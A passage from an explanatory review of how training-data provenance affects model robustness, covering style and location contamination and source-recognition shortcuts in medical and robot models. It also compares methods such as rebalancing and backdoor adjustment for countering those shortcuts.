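Adding other styles to the training data closed 10.6 points of the 24.8-point gap between a model trained on photographs and one that had seen sketches of the tested classes. Models can therefore generalise to a style missing from their training data, so the strongest version of the contamination view, in which models only handle styles they have seen, is wrong. But more than half of the gap remained. The benefit also depended on which styles Kempf and colleagues added, and some slightly lowered accuracy.

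In the third row, adding sketches surprisingly made the model slightly worse at classifying sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. A model trained on sketches of only some classes may learn that any sketch belongs to one of those classes, and so misclassify sketches of anything else. The fourth row supports this explanation, since adding sketches did help when their classes were not available as answers. A record that the training data "include sketches" would not distinguish the two models.

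Sometimes models failed almost completely on the new combinations. DomainNet's "quickdraw" images are simple line drawings. A model trained on all the other styles, plus quickdraw images of some classes, recognised 50.7% of quickdraw images from those classes but only 1.7% from the remaining classes, which had appeared in its training data in other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model processed quickdraw images with fewer of the internal features it used for other styles, which may explain the failure.

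These results suggest another explanation for the small loss in the 2023 experiment. A model might learn to recognize a sketched dog from the sketches of cats and photographs of dogs still in the data. Kempf and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven. Their training sets held about 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than LAION-200M.

### Robots in new rooms

In robot learning, researchers can vary what a dataset contains while the same people collect it with the same equipment. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, did this for tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People demonstrated each task with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments, and a robot arm then attempted it in eight new ones.

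The number of environments mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. The shortfall from a perfect score approximately followed a power law:

1 − score = β · Xᵅ

Here X is the number of training environments, and β and α are fitted constants, with α negative. Each doubling of X shrinks the shortfall by the same fraction. With 8, 16 and 32 environments, each with its own object, extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 400, 800 and 1,600 in total, or 50 per environment. Lin and colleagues then applied this approach to two new tasks. In new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging a charger.

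The demonstrations included none of the test environments, so the robot was not simply remembering rooms. Variety in the demonstrations made the difference, and a label like "collected by our team with hand-held grippers" omits that information. However, the power law is based on only six points per curve, so Lin and colleagues' estimate that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment-object pairs to reach a score of 0.99 is speculative.

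The robot also had training data besides the demonstrations, because its visual system had already learned from a large image collection. When Lin and colleagues trained the same system from scratch, the score on pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03, so thirty-two rooms were enough only with the earlier training on images.

### Cars on new streets

In driving benchmarks, contamination can occur when test scenes share locations with training scenes. NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark in which a model plans a short path for a car in recorded scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided the recordings by area instead, which cut the overlap to 0.2%, and trained the same models on each division. They then compared the two versions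 of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

The three models that use cameras or laser scans scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the division by area. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training data had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The gap was also about 7 points on scenes that were themselves in the original training data, so training on another drive past the same place (domain contamination) raised its score about as much as training on the test scene itself (sample contamination). Two of the models also predicted the layout of roads that were not visible to any camera.

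Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, reached the opposite conclusion, that memorised geography was unlikely to be the main explanation for the performance of a model called DrivoR. Its score in Pittsburgh rose slightly after they removed that city from its training data. When Poh and colleagues did the same with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities.

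The disagreement may come from the tests. Löwens and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that includes re-rendered views away from the recorded route, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. The disagreement may also depend on the model, although DrivoR lost 3.4 points in Poh and colleagues' main comparison. It is still unclear whether memory of places helps in re-rendered scenes.

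Moving a model to a new city combines unfamiliar streets with unfamiliar traffic. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that the SparseDrive planner, when trained only on Boston, had a collision rate of 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. Poh and colleagues found that the same planner's average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79% when the same dataset, which covers only those two cities, was divided by area. Some of the rise in Singapore may therefore come from the streets being new to the planner, whatever city they are in.

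Traffic rules also seem to matter. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that fine-tuned planners transferred almost without loss among Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partially to Singapore, the only city in its data where people drive on the left.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to supply experience that a driving policy's training data lacked. The policy, trained on human drives in Boston, reached its goal in 42% of simulated Singapore scenarios. They then had copies of it practise among one another in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Success rose to over 90%, although every human drive in the training data still came from Boston. This suggests that much of what the Boston data lacked was experience of Singapore's road layout, which the policy could gain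 without data from Singapore's drivers. The practice still used Singapore's map, though, and success was measured in simulation.

Claims about the value of diversity need the same check for contamination. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, compared two training sets of 63,000 driving scenarios each. The more diverse set gave 16.5% lower prediction error in Miami and Austin. But that set was a random sample from a pool, and about three-quarters of the pool's scenarios came from the same Miami and Austin dataset as the test. The improvement may therefore come only from training on the test cities.

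### How the source-based view can respond

Someone who thinks the source determines robustness can accept most of this. Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training distribution without naming the properties responsible. The LAION-Natural experiment identifies one of them, the share of renditions. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single source was best on every test set, which one would also expect if sources differ in what they contain.

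The more serious reply is that models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on photographs as models trained on LAION-200M, and both were above the ImageNet line. This held on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. Renditions cannot explain the advantage, because LAION-Natural has very few. Shi and colleagues' correction removes most of it, lowering the LAION models' average effective robustness from 1.4 points to about zero on ImageNetV2 and from 4.2 to 1.8 on ObjectNet. That part of the advantage can therefore be predicted from the models' two ordinary accuracies, but the correction does not identify the content responsible.

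The content-based view is well supported for renditions and for streets because researchers measured the relevant content and varied it. In other cases, a defender of the view can always attribute robustness to some unmeasured content, perhaps a wider range of camera angles. The defender may well be right, but this is not an explanation until someone measures the angles and varies them.

### What this means for provenance

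ImageNet and LAION both came from the web, yet the share of renditions is 12 to 20 times higher in LAION-200M than in ImageNet, depending on the threshold. Knowing that a dataset came from a web crawl is therefore little help in predicting which shifts a model will handle without measuring the dataset's composition. The measurement also has to suit the intended use. Kempf and colleagues found a shortcut that depended on which classes appeared as sketches, so a count of sketches would not have revealed it.

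Knowing a dataset's composition also does not replace a detailed record of its origin. Poh and colleagues could detect the overlap between NAVSIM's training and test data because every scene came with its position on a map. They could not have told from city names alone whether the two sets shared streets.

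## The case that models learn to recognise the source itself

Image collections from two sources can show the same kinds of thing and still differ in small ways, such as the make of scanner or the way a website shrinks its pictures. If an outcome is more common in some sources than in others, a model can use these differences to infer where an image probably came from, and then predict the outcome that is usual there. Such predictions score well in tests on data from the same sources but become unreliable when the outcome becomes more or less common in one of them.

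This risk is easy to overlook on the content-based view, because a list of the subjects and styles in a dataset would not include traces that nobody thought to look for, or show which outcomes they correlate with.

### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which the player guesses which research dataset a set of images came from. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets. It named the right dataset for 39% of new images, against 8% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy was unsurprising, since some datasets held whole scenes and others single objects. But on cropped pictures of cars alone, taken from five datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech's cars mostly appeared from the side, and many of ImageNet's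 were racing cars.

Models also transferred badly between these datasets. Car classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on images from their own dataset and 27.5% on images from the others. Any difference between the images could have caused that drop, so it doesn't show that the classifiers were recognising datasets.

Researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, Conceptual Captions and DataComp. A neural network trained on a million images from each dataset correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

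As a control, Liu and He split images from YFCC at random into three artificial datasets. A network trained to tell these apart did no better than chance on new images, so the high scores on the real datasets depended on actual differences between them. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of a network that had learned from ImageNet without labels, and it identified the source of 76.2% of images. General-purpose features can therefore contain information about the source even when the network wasn't trained to identify it.

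It is less clear what the marks are. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and accuracy stayed at 68% or higher. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to the same size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When every image went through an extra resizing step that disturbed these patterns, accuracy on real images fell from around 85% to around 70%.

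They then grouped the images by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou take this to mean that the datasets differ little in content, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because grouping picks out the largest differences between images, perhaps animals against buildings, and could miss a smaller difference between datasets. A linear classifier using the same features named the right dataset 67% of the time.

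A model can exploit either kind of mark. Resizing patterns are arguably more troublesome, because a person looking through the images is unlikely to notice them.

### From the marks to a guess

Recognising the source is harmless unless it affects the prediction. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give a formal account of how it can. Let Z be the source of a case, X the input and Y the outcome. They assume the causal structure

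X ← Z → Y

where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A hospital affects how its images look, for example through its scanners. It also affects how common a disease is in its data, through the patients it treats and the records it selects. Provenance shift occurs when

P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z)

and the causal structure stays the same. One of Tan and colleagues' examples is a model that looks for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites. For the training data, one site picks out notes that are likely to contain such mentions. Once the model is in use, the site sends its ordinary notes, and far fewer of them mention drug abuse. The site's style of writing hasn't changed, but the model overestimates drug abuse there because it learned to associate that style with a high rate.

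To show where the error comes from, Tan and colleagues consider the parts of the input that carry no direct information about the outcome, which are the marks. With a finite number of sources, a prediction from the marks alone is

P(Y | marks) = Σ P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | marks)

with the sum taken over all sources z. The term P(Z | marks) is the model's ability to recognise the source. The term P(Y | Z) is how common the outcome is in each source. A provenance shift changes P(Y | Z), while the model goes on recognising sources as well as before and applying the old rates to them.

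Suppose that 40% of patients at hospital A have a disease and 5% at hospital B, and that the marks on an image point to A with probability 0.95. From the marks alone, the probability of disease is

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.3825

or about 38%. Now suppose that A's prevalence falls to 5%, perhaps because it has begun to scan everyone who is admitted. Both hospitals now have a prevalence of 5%, so the right answer is 5% wherever the image came from. A model that still answers 38% is more than seven times too high.

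Real images also contain evidence of the disease itself, but this doesn't remove the error. If an image shows a shadow that is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones at both hospitals, the odds of disease triple by Bayes' rule. A model that starts from 38% would then reach 65% and classify the patient as ill, whereas starting from the correct 5% would give 14%.

The model's original answer of 38% is the right estimate from the marks as long as the prevalences hold, and a model that ignored the marks would be less accurate on average. Using the marks will therefore improve scores on held-back data from the same two hospitals. But relying on them is risky, because prevalence can change without any change in the disease or in how it looks on a scan.

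Someone who monitors only the total number of cases can miss the change. If A and B supply equal numbers of images and swap prevalences, overall prevalence stays at 22.5%, but the model will now overestimate risk at A and underestimate it at B.

The definition covers only sources that appeared in training, but the same reasoning suggests a problem at new ones. If a third hospital's images look like A's, the model's predictions there may reflect A's prevalence instead of the third hospital's own.

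### Measuring the shift

To measure how strongly an outcome is tied to a source, Tan and colleagues compare its frequency in two sources:

log α = log₁₀ [ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ]

If the outcome is equally common in both sources, log α is 0 and the marks carry no information about the outcome. With hospital A as source 1, log α in the example above is log₁₀(0.40 / 0.05) ≈ 0.9 in training and 0 in use. The difference between these values is the size of the provenance shift.

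Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on three datasets: notes about drug abuse, hospital notes used to predict death, and hate speech. Each dataset had two sources. They sampled the training data so that positive cases were four times as common in one source as in the other (log α = −0.6). Half of all cases were positive and each source supplied half the data, so the rates were 80% and 20%. They then tested the classifiers on samples with log α between −1 and 1, keeping the overall share of positive cases and the share of data from each source fixed.

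Worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst, fell almost linearly as the link between source and outcome weakened and then reversed. Log α explained 86%, 94% and 97% of this variation in the three datasets. Accuracy under the original conditions poorly predicted accuracy after the shift, even among copies of one classifier that differed only in their random starting point.

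The design isolates the mechanism well, because the totals never changed. It doesn't show how often shifts of this size happen in practice. Reversing rates of 80% and 20% is drastic, and the experiments tested only one direction of change from a single starting value.

Large pretrained language models offer some protection, but not much. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect drug abuse from two language models' numerical descriptions of clinical notes. In one setting, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.044 for each unit of log α with Sentence-BERT and by 0.024 with Llama 2. In another, it fell by 0.012 with Llama 2 and by 0.016 with a crude method that only recorded which words each note contained. All of these losses are small, but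 the measure covers all the notes together and can hide a large loss in one group.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Tan and colleagues created their shifts artificially, whereas *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used existing differences between four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images. Fluid in the lungs, for example, appeared in 26.0% of images in the CheXpert collection and 1.2% in PadChest. These rates correspond to a log α of about 1.3, a stronger link than the one Tan and colleagues built into their training data.

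For each of nine diagnostic labels, Compton and colleagues trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both models on new patients from both hospitals, divided the patients into four groups (the ill and the healthy at each hospital), and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations of label, original hospital and added hospital (43%), even though half of the test groups came from the added hospital. When they held the number of training images constant, the figure rose to 51%.

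To check whether the models were using the hospital as a shortcut, Compton and colleagues split the patients by whether the shortcut would classify them correctly. A model that predicts "ill" at the hospital with more disease and "healthy" at the other is right only about ill patients at the first and healthy patients at the second. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the rest. Getting better at recognising the disease should not make a model less accurate for any group, so this pattern is good evidence of a shortcut.

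Some of the loss may have another cause. Adding a hospital with little disease makes the disease rarer in the combined training data, and a model trained on that data will tend to classify fewer patients as ill at either hospital. That alone could lower accuracy for ill patients. Compton and colleagues found that the damage tended to be greatest when the added hospital had a much lower prevalence than the original, which both explanations predict. Equalising the prevalences improved results in 45 of the 47 cases, but it also made the disease more common overall, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. The experiments by Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the disease's overall frequency fixed.

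X-rays carry strong marks of their source. Compton and colleagues took models trained only to detect disease and applied linear classifiers to their internal features. The classifiers identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the disease model's training data, but predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy. In a separate test, a network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray identified which of the four collections it came from 73% of the time, against 25% by chance.

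Adding another hospital's data nearly always made the models better at detecting an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, even though the prevalence of both varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see than pneumonia, so a model benefits less from using marks that identify the hospital. They did not test this, and differences in how the hospitals label pneumonia could also explain the result.

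### Tissue images and the question of use

A model may encode an image's source without relying on it. Encoding the source matters most in foundation models, large networks that learn from unlabelled data and serve as the basis for many later tools. If a foundation model's representations of images strongly encode their source, every tool built on the model receives that information too.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue in different ways, which gives each centre's images a characteristic look. The test set had 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres, with each type coming from at least three centres. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, and images with similar lists are neighbours.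 For every image, the researchers found the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts added up over all images. Above 1, cancer type influences the arrangement more than the centre does. Only one model, Virchow2, passed that mark, with 1.2. The lowest of the ten was Phikon-v2, at 0.74, which was less robust than its predecessor Phikon, at 0.84. Kömen and colleagues found similar traces of the hospital in pathology models at about the same time.

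The index compares two influences without measuring the size of either. In this test set, two images picked at random are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre, so a model that ignored both would also score about 1. The marks can still be present when the index is high. A simple classifier could predict the centre from Virchow2's output with 95.7% accuracy, and the cancer type with 78.6%. For Phikon-v2 the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%.

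To find out whether the marks led to wrong diagnoses, de Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When it is wrong, one can identify the neighbours that caused the error. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of them would come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, the closest of them came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. Logistic regression, another common type of classifier, tended to fail on the same images.

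A foundation model arguably should record every visible difference between images, including differences in staining, but de Jong and colleagues doubt that whoever builds a diagnostic tool on it can cleanly remove the marks later. Centres treat different patients, so information about the centre is probably entangled with information about disease, and removing one may damage the other. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their misleading neighbours are better evidence that the marks matter, because they connect the marks to particular errors.

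### Robots trained on separate collections

Large robot datasets often combine recordings that different laboratories made independently. Each laboratory has its own room, camera position and set of tasks, so the camera view can reveal which task to expect. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies (models that choose a robot's actions) trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings. In simulation, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in another part.

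Xing and colleagues analyse a simple case with two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no camera views. Within each sub-dataset, every task is equally likely to appear from every view. They measure how much the view reveals about the task using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It comes to

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and views within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits. If each sub-dataset has one task and one view, C is 0 and I is 1, so the view gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, C is 8 and I falls to 1/3.

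More variety within each sub-dataset therefore weakens the link between view and task, because each view goes with more possible tasks, but the view still reveals the sub-dataset. Making the sub-datasets overlap is a more direct remedy. Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with a pretrained policy called π0. They fine-tuned it on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the policy often reached for the object that had gone with that view in training, whatever the instruction, and it succeeded in only 20% of attempts. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions, success on the swapped combinations rose to 75% and the policy stopped using the shortcut. The experiment was small, but it directly changed the link between source and task.

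Extra variety can also make things worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten by giving each task its own view. MiniVLA, a policy that had succeeded at some new combinations of task and view before the change, then failed at all of them. Lin and colleagues' robots benefited from training in many rooms, but each policy learned only one task, so it could not have used the room to tell which task to do.

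### When adding sources helps

These results run against the common advice to gather data from as many places as possible, but there is also evidence for that advice. Adding a hospital improved worst-group accuracy in 61 of Compton and colleagues' 108 cases, and an earlier study of chest X-rays by Zech and colleagues found that pooling two sources raised average accuracy. Liu and He trained networks on six image datasets separately and on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images. The network trained on the mixture had the lowest average error, but on each dataset's test images, the network trained only on that dataset did better, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' results on mixtures.

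A new source is most likely to help when it supplies something the existing data lack. Compton and colleagues suggest that a hospital with very few ill patients can benefit from the data of one with many, because the model then has enough examples to learn what the disease looks like. This gain can outweigh the harm from a shortcut, so an improvement after adding a source doesn't prove that the model ignores the marks that identify each source. The shortcut is less dangerous when the outcome is about equally common in every source, or when the evidence for the outcome is easy to see.

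It also helps if the new source resembles the place where people will use the model. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, tested this on records from intensive care units at 12 US hospitals. They trained three types of model to predict death, using 1,500 patients from each hospital. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding data from a second hospital had very uneven effects. One hospital's data raised the AUC at another by 0.08 but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

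Shen and colleagues used source recognition to choose which hospitals' data to add to a model's training set. They trained a classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where they wanted good predictions. The more confidently the classifier could separate the two, the more distant they considered the candidate. At one hospital, a model trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. A random mixture from all the hospitals left it unchanged. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not reliably predict which hospitals would help.

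The measure is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUC when a model moved from one hospital to another was −0.30, and for one neural network even the three most distant hospitals helped slightly at a different site. A higher AUC may also have hidden harm to some patients. At the hospital where adding the closest three raised AUC, accuracy in the worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, though the groups were small. Shen and colleagues did not test whether their models recognised hospitals, so their results show that an added source can do harm, but not that marks were the reason.

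Before training a model, developers can check whether it could gain from a shortcut. To do this, they need the source of every record and the frequency of the outcome in each source. Compton and colleagues needed only a table of disease rates by hospital to show that a model could gain by recognising CheXpert or PadChest. If someone had merged the four collections and discarded the hospital names, the marks would still have been in the pixels, but nobody could have calculated the rates that made them useful.

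## Whether source labels can be used to train more robust models

If records keep their hospital names, a developer can use the names in training to try to stop the model from relying on which hospital a record came from. Researchers have proposed many methods for this. In the most direct comparison so far, the crudest method worked best but still left large errors.

### Rebalancing

In the earlier example, 40% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B had a disease. If each hospital supplies 1,000 images, A has 400 ill and 600 healthy patients, and B has 50 ill and 950 healthy. *Rebalancing* changes how much each of these groups counts in training until the hospital no longer predicts the disease. One way is to weight each record by

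w(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

where P(y) is the overall frequency of outcome y, P(z) is the share of the data from source z, and P(y, z) is the frequency of the two together. If outcome and source were unrelated, every weight would be 1. Here an ill patient at A gets a weight of 0.1125/0.2 ≈ 0.56 and an ill patient at B gets 0.1125/0.025 = 4.5. After weighting, 22.5% of patients are ill at both hospitals. The model may still be able to recognise the hospital, but doing so no longer improves its predictions.

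A developer can also resample the records, either by repeating records from the rarer groups (upsampling) or by discarding records from the more common ones (downsampling). Downsampling to make the four groups equal in size would keep 50 records from each, or 200 of the original 2,000.

Rebalancing requires examples of every outcome from every source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a dataset without them. The dataset pools specimens from eight studies to train a network that assigns one of 16 gene labels, but each label comes from only one study. Knowing the study removes 69% of the uncertainty about the label, and no weighting can separate study from label because the missing combinations have no records to weight.

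Rebalancing can fail even when the data include every combination of source and outcome. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that rebalancing is not equivalent to removing the causal link between source and outcome. They advise against using it without first working out the causal structure of the application.

### Backdoor adjustment

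A model's prediction can be written as an average over the possible sources:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

Here P(z | x) is again the model's ability to recognise the source. *Backdoor adjustment*, a technique from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, replaces this term with the source's overall share of the data:

P_adjusted(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Ding and colleagues applied backdoor adjustment to clinical notes by training a logistic regression on each note's features plus an indicator of its source. To classify a new note, they ran the regression once for each source, as if the note had come from there, and averaged the predictions, weighting each source by its share of the training data. The method therefore doesn't require knowing the new note's true source.

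In the earlier example, the image shows a shadow three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones, and the chance of disease is 67% at hospital A and 14% at hospital B. If the two hospitals are weighted equally, the adjusted prediction is 40% at both.

In one of Ding and colleagues' settings, the precision-recall score with Sentence-BERT fell by 0.035 for each unit of log α (the strength of the link between source and outcome) without adjustment, and by 0.005 with it. Adjustment helped Llama 2 less. A more stable score is not necessarily higher, however. An earlier paper by the same group, *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), found that an adjusted model using only the presence of words beat the unadjusted one only when the shift was towards the minority source.

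The method also seems ill-suited to networks that adjust all their weights during training. When Tan and colleagues tried it on one, the lowest accuracy for any group on the notes about drug abuse was 52%, compared with 83% under ordinary training. The method beat ordinary training on two of five datasets. The comparison somewhat favored ordinary training, because they tuned its settings but not those for backdoor adjustment.

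### Invariant learning

*Invariant learning* puts a requirement on the model f itself:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This means that among cases with the same outcome, the model's predictions do not depend on the source. Ill patients at A and B should be equally likely to be classified as ill, and the same goes for healthy patients. Without the condition on Y, the model would have to classify the same share of patients as ill at both hospitals, although A has eight times as many ill patients.

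To see why this gives robustness, write the frequency of a prediction ŷ as a sum over outcomes and sources:

P(ŷ) = Σ P(ŷ | y, z) · P(y | z) · P(z)

If the requirement holds, P(ŷ | y, z) equals P(ŷ | y), and the sum reduces to Σ P(ŷ | y) · P(y). This sum doesn't contain the rates P(y | z), which change in a provenance shift. Tan and colleagues use this argument to show that the model's expected error stays constant as long as the overall frequency of the outcome does.

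That condition is easy to violate. If A's prevalence falls to 5%, overall prevalence falls from 22.5% to 5%. The correct probability for a patient with the shadow is then 14% at both hospitals. Backdoor adjustment gives 40%, which no longer depends on the hospital but is far too high.

Most invariant methods add a penalty to the training objective. In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess the source from the main network's features, and the main network learns to minimise

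prediction loss − λ · source-guessing loss

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The features should therefore predict the outcome while making the source hard to guess. A method called CORAL instead penalises differences between sources in how the features vary together. Both compare all the cases from one source with all the cases from another, so they push towards independence from Z without the condition on Y. A variant of adversarial training called CDANN also gives the outcome to the guessing network, which comes closer to the stated requirement.

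### Comparing the methods

Tan and colleagues' main comparison covers all nineteen algorithms in their toolkit except backdoor adjustment. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on the three two-source datasets, again with positive rates of 80% and 20% in training, and tested it with these rates reversed. They tried 16 settings for each algorithm and ran the best setting five times. They repeated the comparison on three datasets where another attribute took the place of the source: a patient's sex, the genre of a text, or whether a comment mentions Black people.

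| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, sources | Worst-group accuracy, other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 38% |
| Upsampling | 64% | 56% |
| Downsampling | 65% | 62% |
| LISA | 62% | 60% |
| DFR | 60% | 52% |
| The other 13 methods | 56–59% | 34–42% |

The four methods that clearly beat ordinary training all involve some balancing. DFR trains a network normally, then retrains its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA blends pairs of examples that share either an outcome or a source, but not both. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from implicitly balancing the data.

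A likely reason for rebalancing's success is that it removes, before training begins, the incentive to learn the marks. A penalty leaves the correlation in the data, so the prediction loss still rewards using the marks while the penalty discourages it. Aiming at the wrong kind of independence cannot fully explain the penalties' poor results, because CDANN scored 56% on the source datasets, slightly below ordinary training. Tuning may also have contributed, because Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings on data with the same link between source and outcome as the training data.

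This is cleaner evidence for balancing than Compton and colleagues' mixed results on chest X-rays, where equalising the prevalences also changed the overall frequency of disease. But rebalancing was a strong baseline only in relative terms. On the notes used to predict death, it raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 47%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Downsampling did at least as well as upsampling despite using less data, perhaps because a large network can memorise a few repeated records without learning anything general from them.

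### Removing the medical centre from tissue images

Developers of pathology foundation models want to remove traces of the medical centre before anyone has chosen an outcome to predict, so there is not yet a correlation between centre and outcome to rebalance. They can try to standardise the images or the features instead.

Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, summarise a 2025 study in which Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology models. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), but the models also differed in other ways. Kömen and colleagues then combined stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of images to a common standard, with batch correction, which adjusts the features to reduce differences between centres. Performance still dropped from one centre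 to another.

These scores come from a revised version of de Jong and colleagues' robustness index. The index counts only neighbours with the same tissue type from another centre and neighbours with a different tissue type from the same centre. The score is the first group's share of the total. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that many images have neither kind of neighbour nearby and so do not contribute to the index. On one dataset of lymph-node tissue, the index used only 10–46% of the images, depending on the model.

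Their alternative covers every image. It compares the average distance d_same to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres with the average distance d_other to the nearest images of other tissue types from the same centre:

margin = (d_other − d_same) / (d_other + d_same)

A negative margin means the centre matters more than the tissue. On the lymph-node images, the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of images with Virchow2, which tied for the highest median margin, and for 99.3% with the worst model. Grisi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' features while strengthening the link between centre and diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, but it generally fell less for models with higher median margins.

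Changing the foundation model itself looks more promising than correcting its output. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The index rose even on tissue from five centres not used in fine-tuning. But the researchers work for the company that produced the new versions of the models, and their main text does not describe the fine-tuning procedure, so it is unclear what source information the procedure requires. They also acknowledge that the index does not directly measure performance on a diagnostic task after a shift.

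Differences between slides remain a problem even within one institution. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading small patches of tissue from nine prostate biopsies, taken from nine patients at the same institution. Accuracy was 72–80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide and 47–60% when the test slide was new. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between patients' tumours. HistoEncoder, which was trained on prostate tissue, was the most accurate model on new slides, even though its features also allowed the source slide to be identified most accurately (90.3%).

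### Where source labels do not help

Sometimes the source is not recorded. Tan and colleagues note that if the data also contain no proxy for it, a change in the rates P(y | z) cannot be identified. Some methods avoid source labels by giving more weight to examples an initial model gets wrong. One of these, Just Train Twice, reached 58% on the source datasets, barely above ordinary training, and Tan and colleagues still used source labels to choose its settings.

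A recorded label may also be too coarse or too fine. Grisi and colleagues point out that a centre label combines the effects of staining, scanning and other practices. A hospital's label therefore stays the same when a new scanner changes its images. More detailed labels would record the change, but they divide the data into smaller groups, and the size of the rarest group limits how much data downsampling can keep.

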